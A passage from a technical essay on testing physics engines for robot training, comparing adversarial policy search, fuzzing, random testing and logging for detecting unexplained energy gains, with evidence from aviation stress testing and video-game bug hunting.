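### Trying it on a robot

Running a strategy on the real robot gives the best evidence that it works. If the robot can walk on its elbows, the strategy is physically possible. A failure is harder to interpret, because worn gears, a controller delay or a slippery floor can cause it, as can a fault in the physics engine. To test a suspected energy gain, engineers can measure just the part of the motion that seems to cause it, for example by comparing a ball's speed before and after one bounce.

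Comparing overall success is a less precise test. Zhou and colleagues ranked five policies in RoboTwin and on a real two-armed robot, and the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.40 with the released engine to 0.97 with the repaired one. But four of the five policies scored between 94 and 98 out of 100 after the repair, so chance could easily reorder them. On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts from the scores of eight policies left the correlation with real success at 0.81.

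Some disagreements between engines can't be resolved without hardware. Geometry is enough to show that an engine is wrong when it reports an overlap between shapes that don't touch. But if two engines use different values for how far a gripper's fingers give under force, or for how much speed a foot keeps when it hits the ground, both motions may satisfy every conservation law. More simulation can show how much the strategy depends on the unknown value, but finding that value requires a measurement.

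A motion can be unrealistic even when its energy account balances. On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stayed attached to a gripper after it opened. In one clip, a plate rises 10 cm while touching only one finger. If the plate weighs 0.5 kg, the lift takes about 0.5 J, which the arm's motors can supply.

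## What a search adds to testing, and what an empty search shows

A replay can confirm an energy gain whichever method found it, so a policy search is worth the extra computation only if it finds gains that simpler tests miss. Nobody appears to have compared policy search with simpler tests at finding unexplained energy in a physics engine. The closest evidence comes from PhyFu and from work in aviation and video games.

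### Directed and undirected testing compared

PhyFu chooses its next starting state based on its distance from states that have already passed. Xiao and colleagues switched this rule off and repeated all eight campaigns of 10,000 inputs. With the rule on, PhyFu typically found 30 to 40 percent more failing inputs. The gain was more than 13 percent in every campaign and reached 195 percent in one. The rule took 168 minutes of computing time in 192 hours of testing. It helped most with bouncing balls in Brax and Nimble, where some errors appear only when several objects collide at once.

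These are counts of failing inputs, so the rule may have triggered the same bugs more often without finding new ones. The comparison supports choosing starting states carefully, but it isn't evidence for learning a sequence of commands, because both versions of PhyFu applied random forces.

Aviation provides a more direct comparison. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) measures it against random sampling. Both methods tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary chose the manoeuvres that the pilots made on their own initiative. It received a fixed reward for a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a simulation ended without one, the penalty was the smallest distance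 between the aircraft. The reward also favoured likely manoeuvres.

The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more simulations on the branches that have scored well. The search was compared with random sampling on 100 encounters, with equal computing time on the same laptop. The tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit tested.

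This is the best evidence for search, but it may not carry over to energy audits. The distance penalty lets the adversary improve even when every attempt fails, and according to the paper, a good measure of this kind can greatly speed up the search. Unexplained energy, U, gives no such guidance when a fault is all or nothing, because it stays at its noise floor until the fault occurs.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares two directed methods, tree search and deep reinforcement learning, that steered pedestrians into the path of a simulated car. The paper multiplies the tree search's average computation by 100 to account for the runs needed to be confident in the result. The table shows the average before that multiplication.

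| Scenario | Simulator steps per run, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian who has to change course | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian already on a collision course | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Reinforcement learning took fewer steps than tree search in the two hard scenarios, but about 43 times as many as a single tree search in the easy one. The study did not include a random baseline, which might also have done well in the easy scenario.

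Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with plain random testing on three trained controllers, looking for starting conditions that made each controller fail. The simplest task was to drive a weak car up a hill, and the fuzzers could vary only its starting position. In the hardest, a driving simulator, they could vary 63 numbers. On simple tasks, random testing found more failures, and more varied ones, with less effort than many of the fuzzers. Guiding the search mattered more as the tasks grew more complex. Kang and colleagues point out that earlier studies often left out random testing, so those studies may overstate the benefits of guided methods.

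### Results from video games

Game developers also use learned agents to look for bugs. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted artificial performance bugs in two small games and compared three agents. One learned to play and received an extra reward for each planted bug it found, one learned only to play, and one acted at random. The table gives the average number of episodes, out of 1,000, in which each agent found the bugs.

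| Bugs found in one episode | Rewarded for bugs | Trained only to play | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, at least one of two | 965 | 715 | 12 |
| CartPole, both | 102 | 5 | 0 |
| MsPacman, at least one of four | 971 | 700 | 24 |
| MsPacman, all four | 879 | 25 | 1 |

The difference is large, but the first agent was rewarded for finding these same bugs during training, which took 1,000 episodes in MsPacman. The table therefore measures how reliably it returned to them. An engineer needs to see a bug only once, and the random agent, with no training, found all four MsPacman bugs in about one of its 1,000 episodes.

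Finding unknown bugs is a better test. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2019 evaluation of Wuji, which combines evolutionary search with deep reinforcement learning. The evaluation included two commercial combat games and found three new bugs, which developers confirmed. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. One experiment found six scoring exploits, similar to those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Because reinforcement learning tends to settle on one exploit, the team trained a population of agents to find different ones.

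The hockey agents saved labour, but the comparison doesn't show that they found anything people had missed. Their main advantage is that developers can retrain them when the game changes. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point, noting that scripted tests usually need rewriting after an update. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) recommends using learned agents alongside scripted ones.

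### A fault that ordinary use exposed

Ordinary testing can find the false contacts in PhysX without an adversary. Zhou and colleagues found artifacts in 80 of the 2,060 episodes in which LingBot-VA was trying to do its tasks. At that rate, a random sample of 100 episodes has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one with an artifact. The scripted demonstrations in the benchmark, RoboTwin, also triggered the false contacts. RoboTwin skips any scene in which its demonstration fails, and 16 of the 22 scenes it skipped on the can task contained an ejection.

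No one had checked for the energy jump. An engineer who logged U during ordinary training and evaluation would have seen it without running any extra episodes. Of all the tests, this one takes the least extra work, and it fits Sims's doubt that evolution was the most practical way to debug a physics model.

However, ordinary episodes can reveal only the faults that their tasks trigger. Of the 80 episodes with an artifact, 59 came from five of the 50 tasks. If the benchmark had contained no bowls or baskets, far fewer artifacts would have appeared. A search for energy injection doesn't depend on which tasks the designers chose.

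### When direction matters

A directed search has its clearest advantage when the engine's errors can go either way. Suppose that each contact adds or removes g joules through an engine error, depending on its timing, and that friction removes another d joules. After n contacts with random timing, U is on average −n·d, with a standard deviation of g·√n. A policy that times every contact well gets

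U = n·(g − d)

Suppose each contact adds or removes 0.2 J depending on its timing, with a further 0.1 J always lost. Over 100 contacts, random commands change the energy by about −10 J, plus or minus 2 J, which looks like ordinary friction. A policy that times every contact to add energy gains 10 J. Random timing has about a one in 3.5 million chance of avoiding a net loss. The timed bounce is a fault of this type, since its gains and losses nearly cancel when the ball lands at random times.

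Without friction, testers can distinguish a harmless energy swing from random gains and losses by running the machine longer. The swing stays within the same band, while the total of the random gains and losses spreads out. Going from 100 contacts to 10,000 would widen the spread from 2 to 20 J, which a tester could notice without training a policy. Friction makes this method unreliable because friction losses also vary from run to run.

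A tester could also drop one ball from many heights and check each bounce separately. That works when the tester already suspects a particular kind of contact and can isolate it in a small scene. Search should help most when the timing of a contact depends on the whole machine, for example when a robot has to swing an arm to make its foot land at the right moment.

### Managing errors without locating them

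Some engineers would rather make their policies robust to simulator errors than find the errors. They can vary friction, masses and solver settings at random during training, so a policy can't rely on any one value. They can also penalize suspicious behavior and try the finished policy on the real robot.

The best argument for this approach is that many simulator errors hardly affect the results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the episodes with real artifacts, LingBot-VA's success rate over all 50 RoboTwin tasks rose only from 90.8 to 93.0 percent. On LIBERO, the π0.5 policy's success rate rose from 95.2 to 95.5 percent. The policy succeeded in 96.2 percent of the LIBERO episodes that began with objects inside the floor or table, and in 94.8 percent of the others. An engineer who will test the policy on hardware anyway may reasonably ignore errors of this size.

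But a consistent energy gain can survive randomization. In the basket test by Zhou and colleagues, PhysX threw the can out from 91 percent of the starting positions, and from 90 percent with a heavier can or more solver iterations. Randomizing those two settings would therefore have left the throws almost as common. Lowering the cap on separation speed did help, but the cause was a constant in the source code, which randomizing the engine's settings would not change. Kane's pendulum gains energy at both of the restitution coefficients mentioned earlier, so a policy trained on both would still benefit.

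Penalties aren't a complete answer either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studies simulators for the four-legged robot ANYmal D in which a neural network, trained on recordings, predicts the motion. These simulators were accurate on recordings they hadn't seen, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes when the network no longer supplied the physics. The simulators based on a single network had predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks hadn't learned to predict them. A learned simulator isn't a physics engine, but the policies exploited its errors in the same way. A penalty based on the simulator's uncertainty didn't solve the problem by itself.

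Hardware trials catch a policy that fails, but they usually come late, and they test only that policy. If the engine fault behind the failure isn't fixed, the next policy may learn to exploit it too.

### What a find proves

If a search finds a cycle that gains 2 joules and the energy account is correct, the worst injection available in that engine is at least 2 joules per cycle. This lower bound holds for the robot, time step and command limits that the tester used. A longer search or a better optimizer may find a larger gain.

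An empty search gives no upper bound. *Adaptive Stress Testing* ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters and found a near-collision in 18. For the other 82, the paper says it is uncertain whether no near-collision was possible or the search missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains more generally that stress tests can't guarantee a system's performance because they don't necessarily cover every scenario.

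Random testing that finds no failures puts a bound on the failure rate, which an empty search by itself does not. If n independent random runs all pass, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or one in 10,000 for 30,000 runs. The bound applies only to runs drawn in the same random way, and a policy can steer the simulation into a situation that random commands almost never produce.

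A search can also find nothing because the fault disrupted it. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that agents trained to explore out of curiosity may fail to learn in a buggy environment, and that a single inconsistent frame can affect the whole training process. Capping U reduces this risk in an energy audit, but testers should still check the training record before they call a search empty.

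### Measuring detection power

To interpret an empty search, the tester needs its detection power, which is the probability that it would have found a fault of a given size. The tester can measure this by planting faults:

1. Write faults of several types and sizes into copies of the engine. Examples are a contact impulse that is 1, 3 or 10 percent too large in certain postures, or a false overlap of 1, 5 or 20 mm between two particular shapes.
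2. Save a command sequence that triggers each fault, and record its energy gain per cycle. This proves that the robot's own motors can reach the fault.
3. Run the search 20 times on each fault with a fixed budget and different random seeds. Reward only U, and don't tell whoever tunes the search where the faults are.
4. Count a detection only if removing the planted fault also removes the gain. Otherwise the search may have found one of the engine's own faults.
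5. Plot the detection rate against the size of the fault.

If all 20 searches find a fault, the true detection rate is above 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. This rate determines how much an empty search lowers the chance that a fault exists. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30 percent chance that their engine contains a fault that adds 1 joule per cycle. If the search detects 90 percent of such faults, an empty result lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If it detects only 20 percent, the chance is still about 26 percent.

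Repeating an empty search may add less evidence than it seems to. If each attempt were independent, a search that detects 60 percent of the planted faults would miss a fault three times in a row only 6.4 percent of the time. But the search may find the same 60 percent every time and miss the rest. The tester can check this by comparing which planted faults each run finds.

The method's main weakness is that people plant only faults they can imagine. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael faced the same objection to their 15 injected faults. Restoring real bugs that developers have fixed, such as the old PhysX threshold or Nimble's doubled impulses, would help. So would a comparison with human testers. Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019), in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, built three games containing 45 bugs and recorded 427 attempts by human testers. A similar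 collection for physics engines would show which faults only an optimizer can reach.

Testers should repeat the search and the measurement after every repair, because the detection rate for small faults may change once a large one is gone. A repair can also introduce a new fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a differential version of its method that could look for such faults. This version simulates two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X allowed a near-collision and the older system, TCAS, didn't. A second search of the same size found 39 on which only TCAS allowed one. An energy audit could run the unrepaired and repaired engines in parallel and reward unexplained energy that appears only in the repaired one.

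### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The planted and restored faults would also allow a fair comparison of methods. Five teams, none of which knows the faults, would work on the same engines and robots:

- One writes small scenes with known energy balances.
- One sends random commands.
- One runs a fuzzer that chooses its starting states as PhyFu does.
- One trains policies on ordinary tasks and logs U.
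- One trains policies to maximize U.

All five would use the same energy account and the same repeated-cycle test. Otherwise, one could appear better at generating inputs only because it used a better check. The robots should range from a single pendulum to a humanoid, since Kang and colleagues' results suggest that random testing will do well on the simplest ones.

Every team would get the same computing time and the same number of working hours. Giving them equal numbers of simulation steps wouldn't be fair, because tuning, training and logging also take time. Zhou and colleagues' monitor added between 7.5 and 11.6 ms to each physics step in RoboTwin's simulator. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, an agent that learned only to race karts trained in about 3 hours, while one that also had to record rendering times needed about 30.

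The score should be the number of distinct faults found, each confirmed by a repair that removes the gain. Suppose the search finds every fault the fuzzer finds, plus six more. If the two methods were equally good, a six-to-zero split in either direction would occur about 3 percent of the time. That result would justify the cost of policy search, especially if the six faults required careful timing. If the cheaper methods found everything the search found, engineers could spend the money on more tests and better logs.

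### Controllers verified only in simulation

Suppose a company claims that its walking robot won't fall, and all its evidence comes from simulation. A search then finds a policy that gains 2 joules per step from the same engine. The claim may still be true, because the company's controller may never use the fault, but the company now has to calculate the unexplained energy U for its own verification runs. If U is above the noise floor in a run, that run's success may depend on energy the real robot won't get. The company should repair the engine and repeat all the runs, since the repair may change the others too.

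An empty search with known detection power makes it less likely that an energy gain of the tested size and type kept the robot upright. This holds only if the search used the same robot and engine settings and allowed every command the controller can give. A proof that the engine has a storage function would be stronger evidence, if someone could extend it to the robot's contacts with the ground.

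Neither result shows whether the engine removes too much energy. Numerical damping can keep a simulated robot upright when the real one would shake until it fell, and a search that rewards positive U will never detect this. The company could look for it by switching off friction and damping in the model and rewarding negative U.

Other errors don't show up in the energy balance. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, lists friction, material deformation and sensor noise among the differences between simulation and reality. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot may fall even though the engine's energy balance was correct.
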